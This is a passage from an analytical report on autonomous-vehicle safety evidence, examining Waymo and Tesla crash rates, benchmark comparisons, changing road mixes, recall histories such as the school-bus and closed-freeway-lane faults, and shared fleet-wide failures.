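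The next review, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, covers 45 crashes from the following six months. In 24, another vehicle hit a Waymo that was standing still. Other people were mostly or entirely to blame in 37 of the 45. The software arguably played a part in four, including one in which a Waymo braked hard for a cat and several cars behind it collided. Of the remaining four, one happened when a wheel came off and three when a passenger opened a door into a bicycle or scooter.

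These reviews allow a rough estimate of how low Waymo's injury rate could go. The software was clearly or possibly at fault in 8 of the 83 crashes, about 10%. Eliminating all such crashes would lower the rate from 0.67 to about 0.60. Also preventing the lost wheel and all six door crashes in the two reviews would bring it to about 0.55, or 85% below the human benchmark. Waymo is already 82% below the benchmark, so it would have little room to improve on this measure, even with perfect driving.

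The estimate depends heavily on who wrote the reports, and most of the descriptions come from Waymo. Jang found that such accounts can mislead a reader. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car was the one that hit, but a language model that read only the companies' descriptions agreed in just 7 of them. A person reading the same text could make the same mistake, though misleading descriptions could not easily account for the high share of stationary Waymos.

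Waymo could also get below the 0.55 floor, because a car can avoid some crashes that would have been someone else's fault. Never causing an intersection crash would cut the number of these crashes by about half. Waymo's cut is 96%, so its cars must also avoid most of the crashes that other people's mistakes would have caused. Jang found that driverless cars in collisions on crossing paths were already stationary at impact 20% of the time, compared with 0.4% for human-driven cars, which suggests that driverless cars often manage to stop first.

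Waymo ran its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are the company's own simulations, but they suggest that careful driving can prevent many crashes that someone else starts.

Rear-end crashes leave less room for this. A car can brake more gently and avoid stopping where nobody expects it, but it can do little about a driver who fails to stop behind it at a red light. Automatic emergency braking in the other car can help. Waymo estimates that it prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. As more cars have it, Waymo's crash rate could fall without any change to Waymo's software. The human benchmark would fall too, so the percentage reduction relative to it might not change.

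If there is a floor of this kind, rear-end crashes should stay level while the others keep falling. The latest reports roughly fit this pattern. Between the December 2025 and June 2026 totals, with Atlanta now included, the rate of front-to-rear injury crashes fell from 0.33 to 0.31 per million miles, and the rate for all other injury crashes fell from 0.38 to 0.30. The second drop is larger, but it is well within random variation because the new miles included only 30 of these crashes.

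The floor is the best-supported explanation for why the overall reduction has stayed near 80%, but a real slowdown in the software is still possible. Waymo had 10 injury crashes between two vehicles at intersections by December 2025 and 5 more by June 2026. These counts are too small to distinguish between no improvement in the software and a one-third fall in its rate of such crashes. Both fault reviews found four crashes in which the software was clearly or arguably to blame, which is also too few to show a trend.

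A slowdown in the software's improvement would be evidence against the claim that the development pipeline keeps working past the human level. Crashes caused by other drivers would also limit how far the crash rate can fall, but that limit wouldn't be evidence against the claim. A tenfold reduction in injury crashes would mean a rate of 0.38, which Waymo is unlikely to reach unless it avoids many more of the collisions that other people start, or other people drive better.

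### Fatal crashes and freeways

A driverless car was involved in a fatal crash for the first time on January 19, 2025, in San Francisco. Shaban, reporting for NBC Bay Area, writes that a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo. The crash killed a passenger in another car and a dog. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit the motorcycle.

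Two of Waymo's three serious crashes happened in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area. Two of the three are probably the crashes that led to the two deaths. The third may be an October 2024 crash in San Francisco, in which a driver crossed the centre line and pushed an SUV into a Waymo waiting at a red light, seriously injuring someone. If so, other people started all three crashes, and Waymo's software had almost no part in them.

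Two deaths are too few to compare Waymo with human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, there would be about three deaths in 271 million miles. A count of two is consistent with an expected number from 0.2 to 7. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, and says it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference.

Freeways are a larger gap in the evidence. Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too limited to compare its safety there with that of human drivers. Its low injury rate in cities is weaker evidence of safety on freeways, where impacts happen at much higher speed and a slow or stopped car is itself a hazard.

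Waymo's comparison can also miss crashes that its cars help cause, because it counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo. This matches how police record human crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in which an SUV entering a freeway tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain. If nothing touched the Waymo, this crash would not count, even if the car's position or speed helped cause it.

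## Checking a system whose roads and supervision change: Tesla

Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with FSD, enough to estimate crash rates precisely. But the drivers were supervising the system and chose which roads to use it on. Both the roads and the supervision have changed since 2024, so a change in the crash rate may not reflect a change in the software.

### What Tesla claims and how it counts

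In November 2025 Tesla claimed that FSD had seven times fewer collisions than manual driving, both major and minor, and five times fewer off the highway, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that a February 2026 update listed 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion North American miles. Tesla's finance chief and board chair have described FSD as "10x safer".

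Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier the company prepared to win approval in Europe, defines how it counts collisions. A collision is major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, and minor if none deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it, so a collision still counts if the driver grabs the wheel just before impact.

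The "seven times" figure compares FSD with an average American vehicle. Tesla calculates that average by dividing federal mileage for all vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes that left at least one passenger vehicle needing a tow. The federal data have no matching split between highways and other roads, so Tesla uses the split from its own manually driven cars.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticized this method in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They object that many cars are towed after crashes in which no airbag deployed, so the human count includes milder crashes than Tesla's. Tesla's cars are also much newer than the average vehicle. NHTSA's own reporting rule covers the 30 seconds before a crash instead of five, and a crash that destroys a car's communications may never reach Tesla's database.

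Tesla replies that the national average has limitations that could make it too high or too low, and that the most direct comparison is between its own cars with FSD on and off. That is reasonable, but FSD's advantage is much smaller on that comparison. The last three rows below come from adding up the dossier's figures for January to October 2025.

| Major collisions with FSD, compared with | How many times fewer |
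|---|---|
| Average American vehicle (Tesla's headline) | 7 |
| Older Teslas without active safety features | 5.9 |
| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 2.5 |
| The same, if FSD had the manual drivers' mix of roads | 1.9 |

Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, made a similar calculation from the November report and got 1.8.

The objections about towing and old cars don't apply to the last row. Lost crash data affects manually driven Teslas too. The five-second rule could still matter, but the gap would disappear only if Tesla had missed nearly one major FSD collision for each one it counted.

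A more serious problem is that people may use the system more at some times than others. Tesla acknowledges that it does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Koopman mentions reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which would put some of the hardest driving in the manual record. Since human crash rates late at night can be several times the average, a difference in when people use FSD could account for much of a factor of 1.9.

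### What a supervised rate measures

Even a perfectly matched comparison would measure the car and its driver together. In the dossier, Tesla itself attributes the low collision rates to the whole arrangement, including the driver's ability to take over and the monitoring that keeps the driver attentive, and argues against judging FSD only on how it carries out manoeuvres.

Suppose the car alone would have *s* major collisions per million miles, and its supervisor prevents a share *c* of them. If supervisors cause no collisions of their own,

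observed rate = *s* × (1 − *c*)

With the manual drivers' mix of roads, the observed FSD rate is 0.26 per million miles, against 0.51 for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The rate for the car alone depends entirely on *c*:

| Share of collisions the supervisor prevents | Rate for the car alone | Compared with a manually driven Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | About half |
| 50% | 0.52 | About the same |
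| 90% | 2.6 | 5 times higher |
| 99% | 26 | 50 times higher |

More supervised miles make the observed rate more precise but don't help estimate *c*. Roth's figures imply about 2,700 critical disengagements for each major crash. If only one in 2,700 of those disengagements would otherwise have ended in a major crash, *c* would be a half, and the car alone would do no better than a person driving a Tesla.

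Data from supervised driving can provide better evidence about whether the software is improving. Tesla says that its drivers now disengage FSD less often and that collisions per mile have fallen. If drivers were disengaging less because they were missing more problems, collisions should have risen, so a fall in both suggests that the software has improved. It could still be far short of the human benchmark.

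Tesla's European tests come closer to measuring the software. FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests on fixed routes in six cities, and Tesla reports no safety-critical events. Its engineers also supervised FSD for about 793,000 miles in Europe without a collision that Tesla blames on the software. But manually driven Teslas in North America average fewer than one major collision over that distance.

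### How a changing mix of roads bends the curve

FSD's major collision rate fell by 20% between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. The improvement was larger off the highway.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles, 2024 | Share, 2025 | Major collisions per million miles, 2024 | Rate, 2025 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 68% | 63% | 0.101 | 0.118 | +17% |
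| Main through roads | 10% | 11% | 0.241 | 0.144 | −40% |
| Urban collector roads | 19% | 22% | 0.672 | 0.383 | −43% |
| Local streets | 3% | 4% | 1.039 | 0.597 | −43% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.251 | 0.200 | −20% |

A larger share of FSD driving was on riskier roads in 2025, which hid part of the improvement. With the 2024 mix of roads, the overall collision rate would have fallen by 26% (95% interval 8% to 41%). The increase on highways could easily be chance, because the 2024 figure is based on only 29 collisions. Off the highway, manually driven Teslas with active safety features improved by only 2% to 10%, much less than FSD did, so safer roads in general are unlikely to explain FSD's improvement there.

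The mix of roads has kept changing. The non-highway share of FSD miles in Tesla's safety reports rose from 36% in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of the company. This shift is large enough to make a small improvement look like a decline. The next example starts from FSD's 2025 collision rates and assumes that the software then gets 4% better on both kinds of road.

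| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway rate | 0.118 | 0.113 | −4% |
| Non-highway rate | 0.340 | 0.326 | −4% |
| Non-highway share of miles | 36% | 42% | |
| Overall rate | 0.198 | 0.202 | +2% |

The overall rate rises from 0.64 × 0.118 + 0.36 × 0.340 = 0.198 to 0.58 × 0.113 + 0.42 × 0.326 = 0.202, even though both component rates fall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. With these rates, the same change in mix would hide any improvement smaller than about 6%. If the share with the higher rate moved back from 42% to 36%, the overall rate would fall by about 6% with no improvement in either component.

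Motorhead argues that FSD has become less safe in 2026. It counts 536 highway crashes with an airbag deployment in federal reports for January to September, up 160% on a year earlier, and 414 on other roads, up 186%. A change in the mix of roads could not explain a higher crash rate on both kinds, but these are counts, and the rates depend on how fast mileage grew. If the 36% and 42% shares apply to the two periods, both rates rose if total miles grew less than about 2.5-fold, and both fell if they grew more than 2.9-fold. 苏 reports that FSD subscriptions grew by 67% in the year to September, but miles may have grown much faster. The count may also include crashes with Tesla's older Autopilot system. These figures are a reason to ask Tesla for mileage by quarter and road type, but they are not enough to establish that safety declined.

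### The driverless record since January 2026

Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on January 22, 2026. By July it was running some cars without them in six cities in Texas and Florida, while its Bay Area service still had a safety driver, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Customers had ridden 2.5 million miles, only 380,000 of them without a monitor, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Dividing crashes by all "robotaxi miles" would therefore have mixed supervised and unsupervised driving.

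Tesla's AI chief told investors that month that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if there were no incidents at all, the true rate could still be as high as about 8 per million miles, by the rule of three. The claim also depends on what Tesla counts as "notable". Motorhead's tally of federal reports shows three driverless incidents a month from May to July, so at least six had probably happened by the time of the call.

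The fleet then grew quickly. Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile on September 3 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), and its quarterly results reported nearly 2 million by the end of the month. Motorhead counts 24 driverless incidents over the same period. The mileage figures come from Tesla, but the full incident count depends on the newsletter's reading of the federal file.

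Separate sources support some of the individual cases. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises a September filing from Dallas, in which a robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour and a rider reported seeking medical care. This is probably the hospital case that Motorhead counts that month.

Incidents per mile fell in September, although Motorhead describes a surge, with nine incidents in August and six in September. There were 18 incidents by the end of August, over roughly the first million miles, and 6 in September, over roughly the second million. If the true rate had stayed the same, a split this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. Companies may still file late reports, and three more for September would make the difference unconvincing.

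Tesla also chooses where the cars run. It often limits the service to outlying areas, and Musk told investors on the July call that Tesla wanted to grow as fast as possible without harming anyone, according to Statementdog's transcript, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). That is a sensible way to expand, but an early record from easier streets may not predict how the cars will perform in a busy downtown.

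### Why these incidents don't match human crash rates

Twenty-four incidents in 2 million miles is 12 per million miles, about three times the human rates for police-reported crashes in the Insurance Institute study. But the federal reports include events that few people would report to the police. With monitors aboard, Tesla's cars backed into a pole or tree at 1 mile an hour and into another fixed object at 2 miles an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Asianet Newsable reports that a driver ran into the back of another robotaxi while it waited at a stop sign.

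The result depends heavily on which human crash rate is used. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compared 14 incidents in 800,000 miles, all from the period with monitors, with three human rates. The robotaxis' crash rate was nearly nine times the human rate for police-reported crashes, four times Tesla's figure for minor collisions, and 3.5 times an estimate that includes unreported crashes.

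Even the comparison with Tesla's own figure for human drivers is unfair to the robotaxis. Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h. The federal reports include a car that backs into a post at 2 mph (about 3 km/h) and stops, but Tesla's figure would leave it out.

One way around the problem is to use the Insurance Institute's estimate that people would or might have reported 22% of robotaxi crashes. At that share, about 5 of Tesla's 24 incidents would count, or 2.6 per million miles (95% interval 0.8 to 5.8). The human rate in Austin was 3.48, so the rate for Tesla's driverless cars could be well below or well above it. NHTSA has since dropped some minor contact from its reporting rules, so the share that should count may be higher. If half the incidents counted, the rate would be 6 per million miles, above the human rate.

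Another check is to compare Tesla with Waymo in the same federal reports. In Jang's data, Waymo has 5.6 incidents per million miles, about half of Tesla's 12 and close to Tesla's rate for September alone. The two companies drive in different places, and Waymo's system is far more established, but the incidents counted are at least similar.

*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the first two months of Tesla's purpose-built taxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals in service. Its headline also needs careful reading, because only four of the eight crashes happened in driverless taxi service, all at about 8 km/h or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The same article says the two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver.

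### Remote drivers

After Tesla took the monitor out of the car, people still sometimes drove it remotely. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the robotaxi, three of them since January 22. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, also describes a filing that Tesla classified as a remote-operator collision. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

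These crashes belong in the service's safety record, although an operator's mistake is not a driving error by FSD. Each takeover marks a situation that the software could not handle, but most takeovers end without a crash, so they never appear in the federal reports. A falling incident rate could therefore come from better software or from operators stepping in more often. Tesla would have to publish remote takeovers per mile to show which explanation is right.

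Tesla's latest mileage figure is less clear than its earlier ones. On December 2, 2026, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised miles. If driverless mileage had kept growing by 10% a week from September's pace, it would have reached about 6 million by then, and reaching 10 million would have required growth of about 20% a week. If the driverless total was 6 million, using 10 million would make the driverless incident rate look 40% lower than it is.

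## Checking whether fixes hold and failures are shared

A crash rate averages over every kind of situation, so it can fall while one failure persists or a new one appears. The three-step argument assumes that engineers remove a failure once they find it, and that new releases don't introduce others. Recalls are one way to test both assumptions. A company recalling a driving system in the United States usually just sends new software to the cars, but it must also file a report with NHTSA describing the fault and the remedy. Waymo's reports give dates for both, so it's possible to check what happened afterwards.

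### The school-bus fault

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless Waymo that did not stay stopped for one in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. The car came out of a side street and stopped beside the bus, then drove around the front of it and down its other side, passing close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after seeing media coverage of the incident. It thought similar earlier incidents were likely, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

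NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so the update clearly introduced the failure.

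The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first case Waymo knows of occurred on September 22. Gradual release is meant to catch bad software before every car has it, but it did not do so here. A fault that appears only in certain encounters with school buses can easily go unnoticed while few cars have the new version.

On October 30, a Waymo safety committee approved an off-schedule software update to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. Waymo installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, and filed the recall on December 10. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

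Before the recall, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while students travelled to and from school. NHTSA asked the company whether it would comply. Education Week (2026) reports that the district's count had reached 23 by late January 2026, and that a spokesperson said violations had continued after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those nine happened before August 20, the August release cannot explain them.

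On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, the date Waymo said the fix was complete. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. The agency keeps the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports.

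"Most" is hard to interpret without that total, because the fleet drove many more miles after the fix than it did with the August fault. Waymo's published totals imply about 30 million miles between mid-September and November 17, 2025, and about 190 million in the following year. If all the incidents fell in those two periods and 60% came after the fix, the rate per mile would have dropped by about three quarters. The rate would have stayed the same only if about 86% came after the fix. Encounters with stopped buses would be a better measure than miles, since schools close in summer, but nobody publishes that count. NHTSA's statement is therefore compatible with the fix having prevented many violations, but not all of them.

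Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. The lack of citations is encouraging because the period includes parts of two school years, but any violations may have gone uncited, since a citation requires a camera or an officer to record the car and an authority to act on it.

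### The same outcome from a different cause

One violation after the fix had little to do with the August fault. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures.)

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus was picking up students on a four-lane street in Austin. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did, and nobody crashed.

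The car correctly stopped and asked for help, but a person gave it the wrong answer. The November update could therefore have worked as intended and still not prevented this violation. Companies say their cars reject dangerous advice from remote staff, but Koopman (2026) writes in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* that this apparently does not hold for school buses.

The Austin case complicates the simple long-tail model's assumption that a failure can be fixed for good. A robotaxi passing a school bus looks like one failure to a bystander, but an engineer would see at least two, and correcting one does not correct the other. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it has fixed a fault while the public keeps seeing the same behaviour.

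### Freeways and closed lanes

Waymo's experience with closed freeway lanes is stronger evidence that fixes may not hold, because the company tried several fixes in the same year. The spring incidents in the next table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn incidents come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

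| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet responds to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and resumed on June 25 |
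| October 1 to November 6 | Eight entries into closed lanes | Updated the software on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones | Stopped driving on freeways nationwide after California banned it from the state's freeways |

The day after the November 9 incidents, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the "recurring incursions" into active construction zones made Waymo's driverless freeway service an imminent hazard.

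Each fix may have prevented some incidents. Waymo doesn't publish its freeway mileage or the number of closures its cars encountered, so outsiders can't calculate whether the rate fell. But the cars still entered closed lanes after three rounds of changes, the last made only three days earlier. Because no single fix prevented all of these incidents, a developer's log should count "driving into a construction zone" as several kinds of failure. Counting it as one will understate the remaining work.

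On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo reported no related collisions or injuries and had not finished the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed the update for this recall on November 6, too recently for anyone outside the company to know whether it works.

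### What freeways add to the problem

Waymo described the recalls as standard steps "as we scale to more complex driving environments". That description is fair, but it also means that Waymo's earlier record, from simpler environments, is a limited basis for a forecast. Its software moved to Atlanta's streets with no visible loss of safety, but it has had much more difficulty on freeways.

A car that can't interpret the scene can usually slow down or stop on a city street, but stopping on a freeway may cause a crash, so the software has to weigh one danger against another. In its July recall report on the spring incidents, Waymo says the cars entered construction zones partly because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. City driving gives the software little practice at that choice, even over millions of miles. A forecast for a new operating domain should therefore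 account for which decisions are new there, as well as how many miles the system has driven elsewhere.

A company can also lower its failure rate by keeping its cars out of conditions they handle badly. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo's first remedy was to stop its cars driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Similarly, the interim remedy for closed freeway lanes is to keep the cars off freeways.

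Both restrictions protect the public immediately, and Waymo was right to impose them. But they aren't evidence that the software has improved, and the failures may return when the restrictions end. If the crash rate falls while such restrictions are in place, that is weaker evidence for the three-step argument than the same fall with the operating domain unchanged.

### Why failures are shared

In three of its recall reports from late 2025 and 2026, covering school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction, Waymo reported that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Cars that run the same software all have its faults, which is why seven Waymos could make the same mistake in the Bay Area on one day. A recall for a badly made part, by contrast, may cover many cars that don't have the defect.

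An unusual event can expose a shared weakness in many cars at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes how hundreds of Waymos stalled and blocked traffic. A dark traffic light is a routine problem for one car, but it becomes more serious when hundreds of cars stop, especially if ambulances need the same streets or all the cars request remote help together.

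Koopman told Yoshida that computer drivers lose "the independence of every driver reacting differently". Engineers call the result a common cause failure, in which one cause makes many units fail that would otherwise fail separately. He pointed out that getting it right with 98% of 1,000 vehicles still leaves 20 in trouble.

That figure of 20 is an average, and a single power cut could strand far more cars if they all fail together. If each of the 1,000 cars has an independent 2% chance of getting stuck, a power cut will strand about 20, give or take 4 or so. If all 1,000 respond identically, the average is still 20, but 49 power cuts in 50 could strand no cars and the fiftieth could strand all of them.

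The same thing can happen with crashes. Imagine two fleets, each with 4,000 cars that together drive 200 million miles a year. The first has 100 injury crashes in an average year, all independent. The second has 80 independent ones, plus a hidden fault that makes a tenth of the cars crash in one year out of 20 on average.

| | Independent failures only | With a rare shared failure |
|---|---|---|
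| Injury crashes in an ordinary year | 100 | 80 |
| Injury crashes in a year when the fault appears | – | 480 |
| Long-run average per year | 100 | 100 |
| Long-run average per million miles | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Typical variation from year to year | ±10 | ±88 |

The average for the second fleet is 80 + 400/20 = 100, so both have the same long-run crash rate. In most years, though, the second fleet looks 20% safer. The chance that five years of records would contain no sign of the fault is 77% (0.95⁵).

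Even in the bad year, the system would have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, who would have about 750 over the same distance at the benchmark of 3.77 per million miles. But human crashes are spread through the year, at about two a day, which hospitals and ambulance crews handle easily. The 400 shared crashes might all happen in one afternoon, which would be more than those services could handle.

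Driving more miles does not necessarily help to find a fault that all the cars share. If a citywide emergency triggers the fault, 20,000 cars in one city get no more chances to reveal it in a year than 4,000 do, and five times as many cars would crash when the emergency came. Expanding to more cities does give more chances. So a fleet's total mileage, though good evidence about ordinary crashes, is much weaker evidence about crashes caused by a shared fault.

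Koopman proposed a full disaster rehearsal in San Francisco that includes robotaxis. He argued that only a trial run can expose unnoticed assumptions, such as a wrong phone number for a hospital. American airports already have to stage a full-scale emergency exercise every three years.

Human failures are not completely independent either. Many drivers can skid on ice on the same morning, and five people passed the same school bus in Austin. But drivers differ in experience, caution and eyesight, so one unexpected situation rarely causes nearly all of them to make a mistake.

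### Fixes are shared too

The best reply to this worry is that a correction also reaches every car, and faster than any road safety campaign could change human driving. A person who learns to stop for school buses doesn't teach other drivers to do so, but Waymo changed the behaviour of 3,067 cars in 12 days. Its flood restrictions covered 3,791 vehicles on the day of the incident that prompted them.

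How much this helps depends on how fast the failure unfolds. If the company in the example could halt its fleet after the first 40 of the 400 shared crashes, the bad year would have 120 crashes instead of 480. That might be possible if the fault appeared over several days. In a power cut, the cars are already stuck by the time engineers understand what is wrong, so a software update can only help in the next power cut. The school-bus fault fell between these two cases. Waymo finished installing the correction eight weeks after its first known case. Fast updates can also spread faults, as the August release did when it carried the school-bus fault through the fleet by the same route as the correction.

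A second reply is that few of these failures hurt anyone. Waymo reported no collisions from the original school-bus fault or the autumn freeway incidents, and its overall injury rate stayed far below the human benchmark. In a separate case in January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026).

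This reply is sound for the average. Waymo's injury rate has not risen back towards the human level even though new faults have appeared and old ones have returned, so the first premise of the three-step argument can hold for the total while failing for particular behaviours. The reply is less reassuring about severity. After 11 entries into closed freeway lanes without a collision, the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as about one in four. One of the Austin violations happened while a student was crossing the street.
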